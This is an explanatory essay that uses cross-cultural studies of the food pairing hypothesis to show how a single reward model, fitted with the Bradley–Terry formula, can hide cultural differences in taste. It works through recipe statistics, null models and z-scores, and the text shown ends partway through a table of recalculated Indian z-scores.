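# Learning a single objective for human tastes that differ by culture

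## What it means to learn one objective for taste

Developers train chatbots and similar AI systems partly on human judgments. People compare possible answers, and a program called a reward model learns from these comparisons to give each answer a score, which is a single number. The developers then adjust the system to produce high-scoring answers. This works well when people broadly agree about what is good. When they disagree, especially along cultural lines, the reward model still gives each answer one score, but it is unclear what that score means. Food is a convenient way to study this problem because tastes differ between cultures and recipes provide a written record of them.

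Suppose one diner, Ana, always prefers potato gratin to beef fried with ginger, and another, Ben, always prefers the beef. If each dish gets a single score, with the higher score going to the dish people prefer, the scores will be wrong about one diner whichever dish scores higher. Equal scores would be wrong about both, because they predict that each diner chooses at random. Collecting more of their judgments will not solve the problem, but using a separate score for each diner would, as would a score that takes the diner as an input along with the dish.

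### The food pairing hypothesis

The food pairing hypothesis, which came from restaurant kitchens, is one well-known candidate for a general score of this kind. It holds that ingredients taste good together when they share many flavour compounds, the chemicals that contribute to an ingredient's smell or taste. *Flavor network and the principles of food pairing* (Ahn, Ahnert and colleagues, 2011) gives two combinations that restaurants have served because of this hypothesis: white chocolate with caviar, which share trimethylamine and other compounds, and chocolate with blue cheese, which share at least 73.

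Heston Blumenthal, the chef of the Fat Duck restaurant in England, was tasting salty ingredients with chocolate when he found that caviar and white chocolate were an excellent match. According to Khymos, a website about the science of cooking, François Benzi later found that the two foods share several amines, a family of nitrogen compounds that includes trimethylamine. Blumenthal then searched for more such pairs in a commercial database covering over 7,000 volatile molecules in several hundred foods.

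When Lizziee, a member of the eGullet food forum, asked Blumenthal how he had arrived at the dish, he acknowledged that the pairing of fat with salt was an obvious explanation, but he thought the match went deeper and attributed it to the amines. He tried other foods rich in amines, including cheese, and some of those combinations worked too. He then looked up the flavour profiles of coffee and basil, which he found unpleasant together, and saw that they had nothing in common. This is a weak test because it relies on one bad pair that he chose and judged himself, and he doesn't mention looking for pairs that share many compounds but taste awful, or share none but taste fine.

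The idea spread anyway. *Network analysis and data mining in food science* (Ahnert, 2013) credits it to Blumenthal and flavour scientists. *Gastrophysics* (2021), a review of research on pairing flavours, attributes its worldwide popularity to a few famous surprising pairings, such as the caviar, and reports that every research kitchen at one time seemed to have a food-pairing poster on its wall. Blumenthal later became less enthusiastic, and by 2010 he was writing in The Times that a shared compound is "a slender justification for compatibility", since any food contains thousands of different molecules.

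Under the hypothesis, the more compounds two ingredients share, the better they should taste together. The number of shared compounds is therefore a universal score, because it doesn't depend on who is eating.

### From comparisons to a reward model

Reward models have the same form, but developers learn the numbers from people's choices instead of reading them from a chemical table. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) breaks the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model, a program that generates text, until it can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences between pairs of its responses and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they use the reward model to score new responses from the language model, and adjust the language model towards the ones that score well.

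Learning from preferences is now only one part of how developers finish a language model. Lambert also lists training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, as in much of mathematics and coding. Learning from preferences matters most where no such check exists, as with style and the many other things people can recognise as better but can't define.

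Food scientists knew long before chatbots that people find it easier to compare than to grade. Bradley (1953), in *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation*, described the problems that arise when tasters score samples on a scale. Some tasters use the whole scale and others only a small part of it. A wide difference between two samples' scores can also shrink when a better third sample is added. A taster with only two samples has the simpler job of saying which is better, and tires less quickly.

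Getting from choices to scores takes a formula, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(y) for the score of an item y. Then

P(y preferred to z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z))))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches certainty as the gap widens. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction. Bradley (1982) acknowledges in *Paired Comparisons* that the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had proposed the same model for chess in 1929, but Bradley came to the subject through sensory testing. Taste panels thus contributed a good deal to the standard formula in today's reward models.

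Bradley's 1982 survey analyzes a taste test of four versions of one product. Tasters chose version 2 over version 1 in 112 of 140 comparisons. Fitted to all 372 comparisons in the experiment, the model puts version 2's score 1.57 above version 1's. Since exp(−1.57) is about 0.21, the formula predicts that tasters would choose version 2 in 1/1.21, or 83%, of comparisons. That is 116 of 140, compared with the actual 112. Nobody compared version 3 with version 4, but their fitted scores predict that tasters would choose version 3 about 62% of the time. Developers of language models depend on such predictions because the possible responses to a prompt are practically unlimited and people can compare only a tiny sample of them.

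The reward model used to train a language model is usually itself a language model, with a small extra layer that converts its internal representation of a prompt and response into one number. For each comparison in the training set, developers compute −log P(chosen response preferred to rejected response), which is small when the reward model gives the human's choice a high probability. They then adjust the reward model to lower the average of this value.

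The last step turns scores into behaviour. A policy is the set of probabilities with which a system produces its possible responses. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the usual goal as raising the average reward, with a penalty for drifting from the original policy. In the ideal case, the solution multiplies each response's original probability by exp(β × r), where r is the response's score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. If two responses start out equally likely and their scores differ by 0.5, people prefer the higher-scoring one 62% of the time. With β at 5, the trained system will produce that response about twelve times as often as the other. Training can thus turn a mild preference in the judgments into a strong tendency in the system, so the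 source of that preference matters a good deal.

### Noise or different tastes

In 28 of the 140 comparisons above, the taster chose version 1. Perhaps version 2 was better for everyone, and those 28 choices were mistakes caused by fatigue or inattention. Statisticians call this noise, or random error around a common answer. Or perhaps a minority consistently preferred version 1. Statisticians call such stable differences between people heterogeneous preferences. Bradley's table of results is consistent with both explanations because it lists how often each version won but not who tasted them.

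More data of the same sort does not remove the ambiguity. Suppose 70% of a very large number of answers favour the gratin over the beef. Every diner might pick the gratin seven times in ten, or 70% of the diners might always pick it and 30% never. The Bradley–Terry model fits both populations perfectly, with the same gap of 0.85 between the scores, so for a pair of dishes a good fit is no evidence that people agree. Asking everybody the same question again would distinguish the two populations. Diners who pick the gratin seven times in ten would repeat their first answer 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while diners with fixed tastes would repeat it every time. But this check requires knowing who gave which answer, and pooled judgments merge many people's comparisons without recording who made them.

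Taste researchers distinguished early on between a judge's consistency and agreement among judges. Bradley wrote in 1953 that judges on panels used to detect differences between products must be able to repeat their judgments, but need not always agree in their preferences. Panels that measure consumer preference must be large and representative of the market. A person who gives the same unusual answer each time is a reliable judge with an unusual taste, and it would be a mistake to average that answer away as error.

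The standard formula treats disagreement between judges as noise. The score r(y) does not depend on who is judging, so everyone shares one set of scores and only chance can produce a dissenting answer. Lambert describes the observed preferences in this model as a "noisy reflection" of underlying strengths, and Halpern and colleagues point out that the usual method makes the people who supply the judgments interchangeable. The formula can also be used without these assumptions, simply to summarise the proportions in a mixed population. The fitted number then resembles the result of a vote (the Borda count, in the idealised case) and no longer measures a quality that everyone perceives.

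Bradley and Terry encountered the problem in their first paper, in a small experiment that Bradley describes again in the 1982 survey. Two tasters compared roast pork from hogs raised on three diets. Each taster judged every pair of diets five times, so each diet could win at most ten comparisons per taster.

| Diet | Wins with taster 1 | Wins with taster 2 | Wins pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
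| 2 | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 10 |

The diets look much alike on the pooled counts. The test for any difference between them gives a statistic of about 1.1, far below the conventional threshold of 6. A separate test of whether the two tasters share one set of scores gives about 8.5, which suggests that they do not. The first taster clearly liked diet 1 least and the second liked it most, but pooling their answers hid these preferences. The pooled scores give a 63% chance that a taster picks diet 2 over diet 1. Scores fitted to each taster separately give 90% for the first and 36% for the second.

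Thirty comparisons are very few, and both tests rely on approximations meant for larger samples, so the results are weak evidence about pork. But the cancelling is clear from the counts alone. Bradley's remedy is to fit the model to each group separately, fit it again to everyone together, and see how much worse the joint fit is. Researchers can do the same with groups of judges from different countries, provided the data record which group each judge belongs to.

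### A cuisine as a group of judges

Recipes allow a similar comparison on a much larger scale. A cuisine replaces the group of judges, and its recipes replace their judgments. The learned objective corresponds to a pairing rule, such as "combine ingredients that share flavour compounds" or "keep them apart". Ahn and colleagues asked whether there are principles of cooking "that transcend individual tastes and recipes", which is close to asking whether one objective could fit every cuisine. They reported that some cuisines favour shared compounds and others avoid them. If that is right, a single rule fitted to all the world's recipes has the same problem as a single score for Ana and Ben. It can favour sharing, oppose it or show almost no preference, depending partly on how many recipes each cuisine contributed.

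The parallel may not hold for several reasons. A recipe is not a comparison, because nobody asked the cook which of two finished dishes was better. Cooks also choose ingredients for reasons other than flavour. Ahn and colleagues mention eggs, which hold a dish together, and paprika, which colours it. A combination may be common because the ingredients grow nearby, and people who eat it regularly may prefer something else. Tastes also differ within a cuisine, just as people in the same country would rate a chatbot's answer differently.

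The objectives also differ. Chemistry fixes the number of compounds that two ingredients share, so recipes can show only whether a cuisine favours or avoids pairing ingredients that share compounds, and how strongly. A reward model can learn any feature of a text that helps predict approval. It also receives the prompt, so its score can take Seoul into account when a user asks for a dinner that a grandmother from Seoul would enjoy. But if the user asks only for a good dinner, the culture of the person judging the answer is hidden context, meaning that it affects the judgment but isn't given to the model, and the reward model gives one score for both diners.

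## How shared flavour is measured in recipes

Ahn and colleagues tested whether cuisines follow a pairing rule. They counted the flavour compounds shared by the ingredients in each recipe, then compared the result with random combinations of the same ingredients.

### From a handbook to a network

Ahn and colleagues took their data on flavour compounds from the fifth edition of *Fenaroli's Handbook of Flavor Ingredients*, which lists the foods in which each compound occurs naturally. The handbook covers about 1,500 ingredients and 1,107 compounds. The recipes use only 381 of those ingredients, which together contain 1,021 compounds and have 51 each on average.

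The researchers had to adjust the handbook's data before using it. The handbook often lists the compounds of an essential oil or extract, and they assigned these to the source food. They also passed compounds down from general foods to specific ones, so beef and pork each contain everything under "meat", and roasted beef also contains everything under "beef". Passing compounds down is reasonable, but it guarantees that closely related ingredients share many of them.

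The result is a network that links any two ingredients that share at least one compound. The weight of each link is the number of compounds they share. Sebastian Ahnert, one of the researchers, gives a simplified example in his talk *The Flavour Network* (2017), where apple has a link of weight 2 to coffee and a link of weight 1 to beef. In the real network, the average ingredient has links to about 214 of the other 380, so the number of compounds two ingredients share matters more than whether they share any.

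A compound counts as either present or absent, so a trace that nobody could smell has the same weight as a dominant aroma. The researchers acknowledged that concentrations and detection thresholds should matter, but had no systematic data on them. Bernard Lahousse, the science director of a company that supplies pairing information to chefs, made this his main objection in Inside Science's *Why Certain Flavor Combinations Melt In Your Mouth* (2011).

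Missing data could also distort the results. Ahn and colleagues repeated the analysis with the handbook's third edition, which has less than a fifth as many links between ingredients and compounds, and found a very similar pattern. They also checked whether chemists had studied Western foods more thoroughly, and found that ingredients typical of North American cooking had only slightly longer compound lists. These checks help, but two editions of one handbook may have the same gaps. In *Flavor Pairing in Medieval European Cuisine*, Varshney, Varshney and colleagues (2013) found that the sign of their result flipped when they switched from this handbook to a fuller database.

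The 56,498 recipes came from two American websites, Epicurious and Allrecipes, and a Korean one, Menupan, which the researchers included to avoid a purely Western view of the world's cooking. They reduced each recipe to a set of ingredients, ignoring quantities and cooking methods, so a teaspoon of vanilla counts as much as a kilogram of beef. Many recipes have identical ingredient lists, and the researchers treated this repetition as a sign of a dish's popularity.

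### The shared-compound score

For a recipe R with n ingredients, the shared-compound score is

N_s(R) = [2 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ |C_i ∩ C_j|

Here C_i is the set of compounds in ingredient i, and |C_i ∩ C_j| is the number of compounds that ingredients i and j share. The sum covers every pair of ingredients once. Since n ingredients form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, the formula gives the average number of compounds shared by a pair.

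Take a recipe with three ingredients, whose three pairs share 0, 3 and 6 compounds. The sum is 9, the fraction in front is 2/(3 × 2), or one third, and the score is 3. (Counting each pair in both orders, as the published notation might suggest, would give 6. But a diagram in the study's supplement shows the researchers dividing the total by the number of pairs.)

Scores vary widely among real recipes. A mustard cream pan sauce made with chicken broth, mustard and cream scores 0, because no two of its ingredients share a compound in the data. A recipe called "sweet and simple pork chops", with apple, pork and cheddar cheese, scores 60.

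A cuisine's score is the mean over all its recipes. Northeastern University's *Adding the flavor to food science*, a news article about the study, reports an average of 11.7 shared compounds for North American cuisine and 6.2 for East Asian cuisine. This gap could arise without a large difference in taste, because some ingredients have far more known compounds than others. A cuisine that relies on those ingredients will score high even if its cooks combine them at random.

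### Comparison with random recipes

The researchers built a null model, a set of randomly assembled recipes, to separate the choice of ingredients from the way cooks combine them. For each real recipe, they drew the same number of ingredients at random from the same cuisine, with each ingredient's chance of selection proportional to how often the cuisine uses it. This weighting matters because egg appears in 20,951 recipes, while jasmine tea, Jamaican rum and 14 other ingredients appear in one each.

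The quantity of interest is the difference between the two averages:

ΔN_s = N_s(real) − N_s(random)

Pairing is positive when the difference is above zero and negative when it is below.

Suppose a cuisine has four ingredients, milk, butter, fish and lemon, uses them equally often, and puts two in every recipe. Milk and butter share 20 compounds, and every other pair shares 2. If half the recipes combine milk with butter and the other half combine fish with lemon, the real average number of shared compounds is 11. A random recipe is equally likely to contain any of the six possible pairs, so the random average is (20 + 5 × 2)/6, or 5, and the difference is +6. If cooks instead always combine milk with fish and butter with lemon, the real average falls to 2 and the difference becomes −3, although the cuisine uses the same ingredients just as often.

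Preserving frequency controls for availability. A region with good pasture may use a lot of butter, but its random recipes will contain as much butter as its real ones. Ahn and colleagues conclude that history, geography and climate do not affect their results insofar as they determine which ingredients are available.

The null model does not control for the kinds of dishes people make. The +6 in the example could come from cooks liking shared compounds, or from cooks making custard and grilled fish as separate dishes and not using milk in the fish dish.

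The researchers therefore tried three other null models. One preserves both popularity and ingredient categories, so a random version of a recipe with beef and onion still contains a meat and a vegetable. Another gives every ingredient in the cuisine an equal chance regardless of popularity, so the random recipes are full of rare ingredients. The last ignores popularity but preserves categories.

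In all four models, North American recipes shared more compounds than the random ones and East Asian recipes shared fewer, though the size of the effect varied greatly. The models that preserve categories are the more demanding check, because they rule out the simplest explanations, such as a habit of combining several dairy products or of using only one meat per dish. However, they don't account for the type of dish, so if vanilla and pepper both count as spices, a randomised cake may contain pepper.

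### Results for five cuisines

The researchers sorted the recipes into 11 regional groups and ran the main test on the five groups with more than 1,000 recipes each. The table gives each group's size and z-score, from Ahnert's talk. A z-score measures how far the real average lies from the random one, in units of the variation expected from chance. By convention, a z-score above about 2 or below about −2 is statistically significant.

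| Cuisine | Recipes | Share of all recipes | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| North American | 41,525 | 73% | 44.9 |
| Western European | 2,659 | 5% | 6.9 |
| Latin American | 2,917 | 5% | 3.7 |
| Southern European | 4,180 | 7% | −2.7 |
| East Asian | 2,512 | 4% | −3.1 |

North American, Western European and Latin American recipes show positive pairing, while East Asian and Southern European recipes show negative pairing. The Southern European group consists of Greek, Italian, Spanish, Portuguese and other Mediterranean recipes, so the difference is not simply between West and East.

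A z-score grows with the number of recipes as well as with the size of the difference, so the 44.9 does not mean that North Americans care about shared compounds fourteen times as much as East Asians avoid them. If the random datasets match the real ones in size, the same North American difference in a sample of 2,512 recipes would give a z-score of about 11. That would still be the strongest result in the table, but much closer to the others. The two negative results are not far past the threshold.

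The researchers also tested pairs of ingredients instead of whole recipes. They listed every possible pair in a cuisine, grouped the pairs by how many compounds they share, and calculated what fraction of each group occurs together in recipes. In North American cooking the fraction rises with the number of shared compounds, and in East Asian cooking it falls. This supports the main result, but the test has its own weakness. A very popular ingredient appears with almost every other ingredient in some recipe, so a cuisine whose popular ingredients have long compound lists could show a rising trend without any preference for combining ingredients that share compounds.

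The sample has more than 16 North American recipes for every East Asian one. This does no harm as long as each cuisine has its own null model, but it would matter a great deal if someone merged the recipes. Averaging the North American and East Asian scores with every recipe weighted equally gives 11.4, just below the North American figure of 11.7. Weighting the two cuisines equally would give 9.0.

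Six of the 11 groups had too few recipes for the main test: Middle Eastern (645), South Asian (621), Southeast Asian (457), Eastern European (381), African (352) and Northern European (250). They make up about 5% of the recipes but cover a large part of the world's population. Later studies added some of these cuisines, including India's, and did not always agree with the 2011 study on the cuisines it had covered.

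The East Asian recipes may also reflect American versions of the cuisine, since two of the three websites are American. Ahn and colleagues compared how often each site's East Asian recipes use each ingredient. The Korean site's figures correlated at 0.79 and 0.82 with those of the American sites, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The sites' recipes therefore use broadly similar ingredients. But the comparison does not show whether they combine those ingredients in similar ways, and the pairing result depends on the combinations.

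### What single ingredients contribute

A cuisine's average could come from a slight tendency across hundreds of ingredients or a strong one in a handful. To find out, the researchers calculated a contribution χ_i for each ingredient i, which is the difference between an actual and an expected amount of sharing:

χ_i = A_i − E_i

A_i = (1/N_c) × Σ_R [2 / (n_R(n_R − 1))] × Σ_j |C_i ∩ C_j|

E_i = [2f_i / (N_c × n̄)] × [Σ_j f_j |C_i ∩ C_j| / Σ_j f_j]

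N_c is the number of recipes in the cuisine, f_i is the number of times ingredient i occurs in them, and n̄ is the average number of ingredients per recipe. The first sum in A_i runs over the recipes R that contain the ingredient, and the second runs over its partners j in each recipe. A_i is therefore how much the ingredient's pairs add to the cuisine's real average. The last bracket in E_i is the average number of compounds the ingredient would share with partners chosen by popularity alone. An ingredient's contribution is positive if its usual partners share more of its compounds than partners chosen by popularity would.

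Most ingredients contribute almost nothing. In North American cooking, the largest positive contributions come from milk (0.53), butter (0.51), cocoa (0.38) and vanilla (0.24), and the largest negative contribution comes from tomato (−0.17). In East Asian cooking, the largest negative contributions come from beef (−0.25), ginger (−0.10) and pork (−0.10).

The contributions can also be used to estimate the size of ΔN_s. Each pair counts towards both its members, so the contributions of all the ingredients should add up to about twice ΔN_s. Ahn and colleagues list the 15 largest positive and 15 largest negative contributions for each of these two cuisines. For North America, these 30 add up to about 2.2, which implies a difference of roughly one compound per pair, compared with an average of nearly 12. Most of the raw gap between 11.7 and 6.2 therefore appears to reflect which ingredients the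 two cuisines use, more than how they combine them.

East Asian cooking is less uniform than its negative score suggests. Rice makes the largest contribution of either sign, and it is positive (0.29). Red bean makes the second-largest positive contribution (0.15). The 15 positive contributions add up to 0.83 and the 15 negative ones to −0.96, so they nearly cancel. An East Asian cook who avoided combining ingredients that share flavour compounds would have to give up many ordinary combinations with rice.

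The researchers then removed the most influential ingredients one at a time and recalculated the z-score. In North American cuisine, it fell from 44.9 to below 2 after they removed 13 ingredients. In East Asian cuisine, its absolute value fell below 2 after they removed 5, which is less surprising because the score started at only −3.1. The effect was then no longer statistically significant in either cuisine.

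### A rule of taste or a few staples

If 13 ingredients out of several hundred account for the North American result, it may be a fact about those 13 and not a general rule of taste. It could also reflect a real rule, which would show up most in the ingredients people use most, and the 13 appear in 74.4% of North American recipes. Without milk, butter and eggs, it is hardly the same cuisine. Removing ingredients in order of how much they contribute to the effect is also bound to weaken it.

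The ingredients that appear in both cuisines' lists of large contributions are more informative. There are 11 of them.

| Ingredient | Contribution in North American cuisine | Contribution in East Asian cuisine |
|---|---|---|
| Milk | 0.529 | 0.055 |
| Butter | 0.511 | 0.041 |
| Egg | 0.151 | 0.033 |
| Orange | 0.095 | 0.016 |
| Black pepper | −0.025 | −0.041 |
| Bell pepper | −0.031 | −0.041 |
| Pork | −0.033 | −0.099 |
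| Chicken | −0.050 | −0.066 |
| Onion | −0.052 | −0.054 |
| Beef | −0.054 | −0.250 |
| Tomato | −0.168 | −0.025 |

All 11 ingredients have the same sign in both cuisines. In both East Asia and North America, butter usually appears with partners that share its compounds, and beef with partners that don't. If the two cuisines followed opposite rules of taste, at least some ingredients would probably change sign. Based on the table, the cuisines seem to treat these ingredients similarly but differ in how much they rely on them.

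One possible reason is that North American recipes are often for baking. *The Backbone of the Flavor Network*, a post on the sociology website The Society Pages, suggests that Americans bake more than other people, or at least are more likely to use a recipe when they do. One would expect a large collection of cake and dessert recipes to feature milk, butter, cocoa, vanilla, cream and egg. Cooks also often use butter for practical reasons. *The networks of ingredient combinations as culinary fingerprints of world cuisines* (Caprioli, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) points out that they use oil, butter and lard interchangeably to conduct heat and stop food sticking to the pan, although the three are chemically very different. Ahn's reply to this kind of objection, as Inside Science reports it, is that recipes evolve, so even an ingredient added for texture has to taste acceptable to survive.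 That is plausible, but an ingredient can taste acceptable without sharing any compounds with the others in the recipe.

Using the same data, Palermo, Caprioli and Albora (2024), in *Food Pairing Unveiled*, removed one ingredient from each of a random tenth of the recipes and had a program predict what was missing. The program favoured candidates that shared many compounds with the remaining ingredients, and it could choose only from the missing ingredient's own category. Without that restriction, it would suggest more dairy products, such as buttermilk, for a custard missing its egg yolk. The program did better than chance overall, but when each region was tested separately, it did significantly better only on North American recipes. Those are by far the most numerous, so a weak effect elsewhere would have been hard to detect.

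Most of the successful guesses came from near-duplicates. Half of all the recipes contain garlic, onion or a close relative. When Palermo and colleagues removed one of these ingredients, it was among the program's top 20 guesses 60% of the time. In seven out of ten of those successes, the program relied on another member of the same family, such as a shallot when the missing ingredient was an onion. These accounted for 97% of the program's advantage over random guessing for this family. The same thing happened with bell pepper and green bell pepper, which have identical compound lists in the data. A cook who uses both peppers follows the food pairing hypothesis only trivially, and the effect would disappear if the data treated them as one ingredient.

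The evidence for a general rule of taste is therefore weak, although the statistical pattern is real. The strongest evidence for such a rule is that the opposite signs remained under null models that preserve categories, which a simple difference in the amounts of dairy and meat would not explain. A good further test would merge near-duplicates and then randomise ingredients within types of dish, for example by replacing cake ingredients only with other cake ingredients.

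The distinction matters when fitting one objective to both cuisines. If East Asian and North American cooks want opposite things from the same dish, they are in the same position as Ana and Ben. But if both like shared compounds in a custard and contrast in a beef stew, a single score could work well for both if it depended on the type of dish as well as the number of shared compounds. The cooks would then appear to disagree only because N_s leaves out the type of dish, which matters to both.

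## Why later studies disagree about which cuisines follow the rule

Since 2011, researchers have calculated shared-compound scores for many more recipes, including Indian recipes, of which Ahn and colleagues had too few to run their main test. The later studies often disagree about which cuisines favour shared compounds and which avoid them, although they should mostly agree if cuisines do differ in this way. Many of the likely reasons concern measurement more than cooking. The researchers used different lists of compounds, matched ingredients to those lists in different ways, grouped countries differently and compared real recipes with different kinds of random ones.

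### India's change of sign

Jain, Rakhi and Bagler (2015), in *Spices form the basis of food pairing in Indian cuisine*, analysed 2,543 recipes from TarlaDalal, an Indian recipe website. Two ingredients in the same recipe share 5.9 compounds on average, compared with 9.4 in random recipes. The researchers concluded that Indian cuisine has a stronger pairing bias than anyone had reported for another cuisine.

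A national average could hide regional differences, because a few regions with strong negative pairing might outweigh others with none or with positive pairing. Jain, Rakhi and Bagler (2015), in *Analysis of Food Pairing in Regional Cuisines of India*, divided the recipes among eight cuisines and found negative pairing in all eight. The difference ranged from −0.758 for Mughlai cooking, which descends from a royal cuisine, to −4.523 for the cooking of Maharashtra, in western India. The eight results are not independent, because every recipe came from the same website. The eight recipe counts also add up to 2,917, so some recipes seem to belong to more than one cuisine.

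Ganesh Bagler, who worked on both Indian studies, later co-wrote a much larger one. In *Data-driven investigations of culinary patterns in traditional recipes across the world*, Singh and Bagler (2018) analysed 45,772 recipes from 22 regions and found positive pairing in 16, now including the Indian Subcontinent, and negative pairing in 6. They acknowledge that some of their results contradict earlier ones, and suggest that the quality and completeness of the data are a key factor.

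The overlap between the two analyses helps narrow down the cause of the reversal. Both used the same score and the same kind of random recipes, and TarlaDalal supplied up to 2,609 of the 4,058 recipes in the 2018 Indian group. The added recipes alone are unlikely to have changed the sign. If 2,609 recipes still averaged 3.6 compounds below random, the other 1,449 would have to average about 6.4 above it to bring the overall average to zero, which is almost twice the original effect in the opposite direction. The more likely causes are the new compound lists and the new way of matching ingredients to them.

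### How well the 2011 and 2018 results agree

Fourteen of the 22 regions belonged to a group that Ahn and colleagues tested in 2011.

| Region in 2018 | Recipes in 2018 | Group in 2011 | Pairing in 2011 | Pairing in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USA | 16,118 | North American | Positive | Positive |
| Canada | 1,112 | North American | Positive | Positive |
| France | 2,703 | Western European | Positive | Positive |
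| Mexico | 3,138 | Latin American | Positive | Positive |
| Caribbean | 1,103 | Latin American | Positive | Positive |
| South America | 310 | Latin American | Positive | Positive |
| Japan | 580 | East Asian | Negative | Negative |
| Korea | 301 | East Asian | Negative | Negative |
| China | 941 | East Asian | Negative | **Positive** |
| Italy | 7,504 | Southern European | Negative | **Positive** |
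| Greece | 934 | Southern European | Negative | **Positive** |
| Spain | 816 | Southern European | Negative | **Positive** |
| British Isles | 1,075 | Western European | Positive | **Negative** |
| German-speaking countries | 487 | Western European | Positive | **Negative** |

The signs agree for 8 of the 14 regions. Shuffling the 2018 signs at random among these regions would give 7.4 agreements on average, so the match is barely better than chance.

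Some of the disagreement may arise because the 2011 study tested groups of countries, and a country can differ from its group. In the 2018 collection, French recipes outnumber British and German-speaking ones combined by almost two to one. If the proportions were similar in the 2011 study, French cooking could have made the Western European group positive even if British cooking was negative. Likewise, Korean and Japanese recipes could have outweighed Chinese ones in the East Asian group, especially since one of the three websites was Korean.

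Grouping is a poor explanation for Southern Europe. Italy, Greece and Spain made up most of that group, and all three changed sign.

Merging cuisines can also create a pattern that none of them has. In the earlier example, milk and butter share 20 compounds, and every other pair of the four ingredients shares 2. Suppose one cuisine only combines milk with butter, and another only combines fish with lemon. Each has only one possible pair, so its real recipes can't differ from its random ones. If the two are merged in equal numbers, the real recipes share 11 compounds on average and the random ones share 5. The merged group shows strong positive pairing only because each cuisine kept to its own ingredients. This is a reason to be cautious about results for broad regions, such as the 2018 study's single result for Africa, which is based on 651 recipes.

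The other eight regions in the 2018 study have no 2011 result to compare with. Results were negative for Eastern Europe and Scandinavia, and positive for Africa, the Middle East, the Indian Subcontinent, Thailand, the rest of South East Asia, and Australia and New Zealand. Research on some of these cuisines is still sparse. Al-Razgan, Tallab and Alfakih studied Saudi cooking in *Exploring the Food Pairing Hypothesis in Saudi Cuisine Using Genetic Algorithm* because they knew of no reported studies of Arab cuisines.

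### Popular ingredients and preferred combinations

The 2011 study's main null model draws ingredients in proportion to how often a cuisine uses them. The Indian studies and the 2018 study instead based their main results on a model that gives every ingredient in the cuisine an equal chance. In the Indian data, cayenne appears in 1,179 recipes and cocoa in 10, but a random recipe from the equal-chance model is as likely to contain one as the other.

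The choice matters because a comparison with uniformly random recipes adds together two different things:

N_s(real) − N_s(uniform) = [N_s(real) − N_s(frequency)] + [N_s(frequency) − N_s(uniform)]

N_s(frequency) is the average for random recipes that preserve each ingredient's popularity, and N_s(uniform) is the average for random recipes that ignore it. The first bracket is the 2011 measure and reflects how cooks combine the ingredients they use. The second bracket depends only on which ingredients are popular, so it is positive when popular ingredients tend to share more compounds than rare ones, even if cooks combine them at random.

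In the four-ingredient example, suppose cooks are four times as likely to use milk or butter as fish or lemon, but otherwise choose two ingredients at random. Their recipes will average 11.6 shared compounds, compared with 5 for uniformly random recipes, so the cuisine appears to have strong positive pairing. But random recipes drawn with the cooks' own probabilities also average 11.6, so the cuisine shows no preference for shared compounds when compared with them.

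Ingredient popularity seems to explain the pattern in real recipes too. Jain and colleagues reproduced the negative pattern in the regional cuisines with random recipes that preserved how often each ingredient is used, but not with ones that preserved only ingredient categories. Singh and Bagler likewise report that popularity accounts for the pattern "to a large extent" in all 22 regions. Their 16 positive and 6 negative results therefore mostly reflect which ingredients each region uses a lot.

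A simulation in Jain and colleagues' study of Indian cuisine as a whole helps show how much popularity could explain. They started with 20 random recipes of seven ingredients each. A program then repeatedly copied a recipe and tried twice to replace an ingredient, accepting a replacement only if it had a higher "fitness" than the original. When fitness was random, the simulated recipes averaged 8.8 shared compounds. When fitness followed an ingredient's popularity in India, the average was 6.2, close to the 5.9 of real Indian recipes. The program used no information about flavour compounds, but it reproduced about nine-tenths of the gap between real and uniformly random recipes.

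The contributions of single ingredients support the same conclusion. Jain and colleagues calculated these with the 2011 formula, which compares an ingredient's actual partners with partners chosen by popularity. The 15 largest positive contributions add up to 1.37 and the 15 largest negative ones to −0.87. Since contributions add up to about twice the difference, these 30 ingredients imply positive pairing of about 0.25 compounds. This estimate is rough, because the remaining 164 ingredients could change its sign, but it is far from −3.6. By the 2011 measure, Indian cuisine could show either positive or negative pairing.

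One result from Jain and colleagues might show a real rule about combinations. Replacing each spice with a randomly chosen spice changed the average by 4.2 compounds, whereas doing the same within other categories made no significant difference. They concluded that every spice has a particular place in its recipe. However, replacing the spices this way preserved the popularity of all the other ingredients but not that of the spices. Cayenne, which appears in nearly half the recipes, would mostly be replaced by much rarer spices. The result could therefore be another effect of popularity, and repeating the test with spices drawn in proportion to their use would show whether it is.

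The choice of null model doesn't explain every disagreement. Ahn and colleagues also tried uniformly random recipes, and the signs for North America and East Asia stayed the same. The two Indian results came from the same null model but had opposite signs.

### Z-scores and the number of random recipes

Singh and Bagler write that none of their 22 cuisines is indistinguishable from random. Their formula makes that result almost inevitable:

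Z = √n_rand × (N_s(real) − N_s(random)) / σ_rand

Here n_rand is the number of random recipes and σ_rand is the standard deviation of their scores. The researchers chose to generate 100,000 random recipes for each cuisine, so a difference of just 0.1 standard deviations gives a Z-score of about 32. Generating four times as many would double the Z-score to about 63 without adding any information about what people cook.

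Simulating more random recipes makes their average more precise, but the average for the real recipes remains uncertain. The Korean average rests on 301 recipes, and a different set of 301 would give a somewhat different average. If the Z-score is calculated with 301 as the sample size, a difference of 0.1 standard deviations gives a score of about 1.7, below the usual threshold of 2. If the sample size is instead the 100,000 random recipes, a difference of 0.007 standard deviations is enough to cross that threshold.

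The Indian studies used the same formula with fewer random recipes. The last column below replaces the number of random recipes with the number of real ones, assuming that real recipes vary about as much as random ones.

| Cuisine | Real recipes | Random recipes | Published Z-score | Recalculated Z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Indian | 2,543 | 20,000 | −54.7 | −19.5 |
| Maharashtrian | 130 | 10,000 | −52.0 | −5.9 |
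| Mughlai | 179 | 10,000 | −10.2 | −1.4 |

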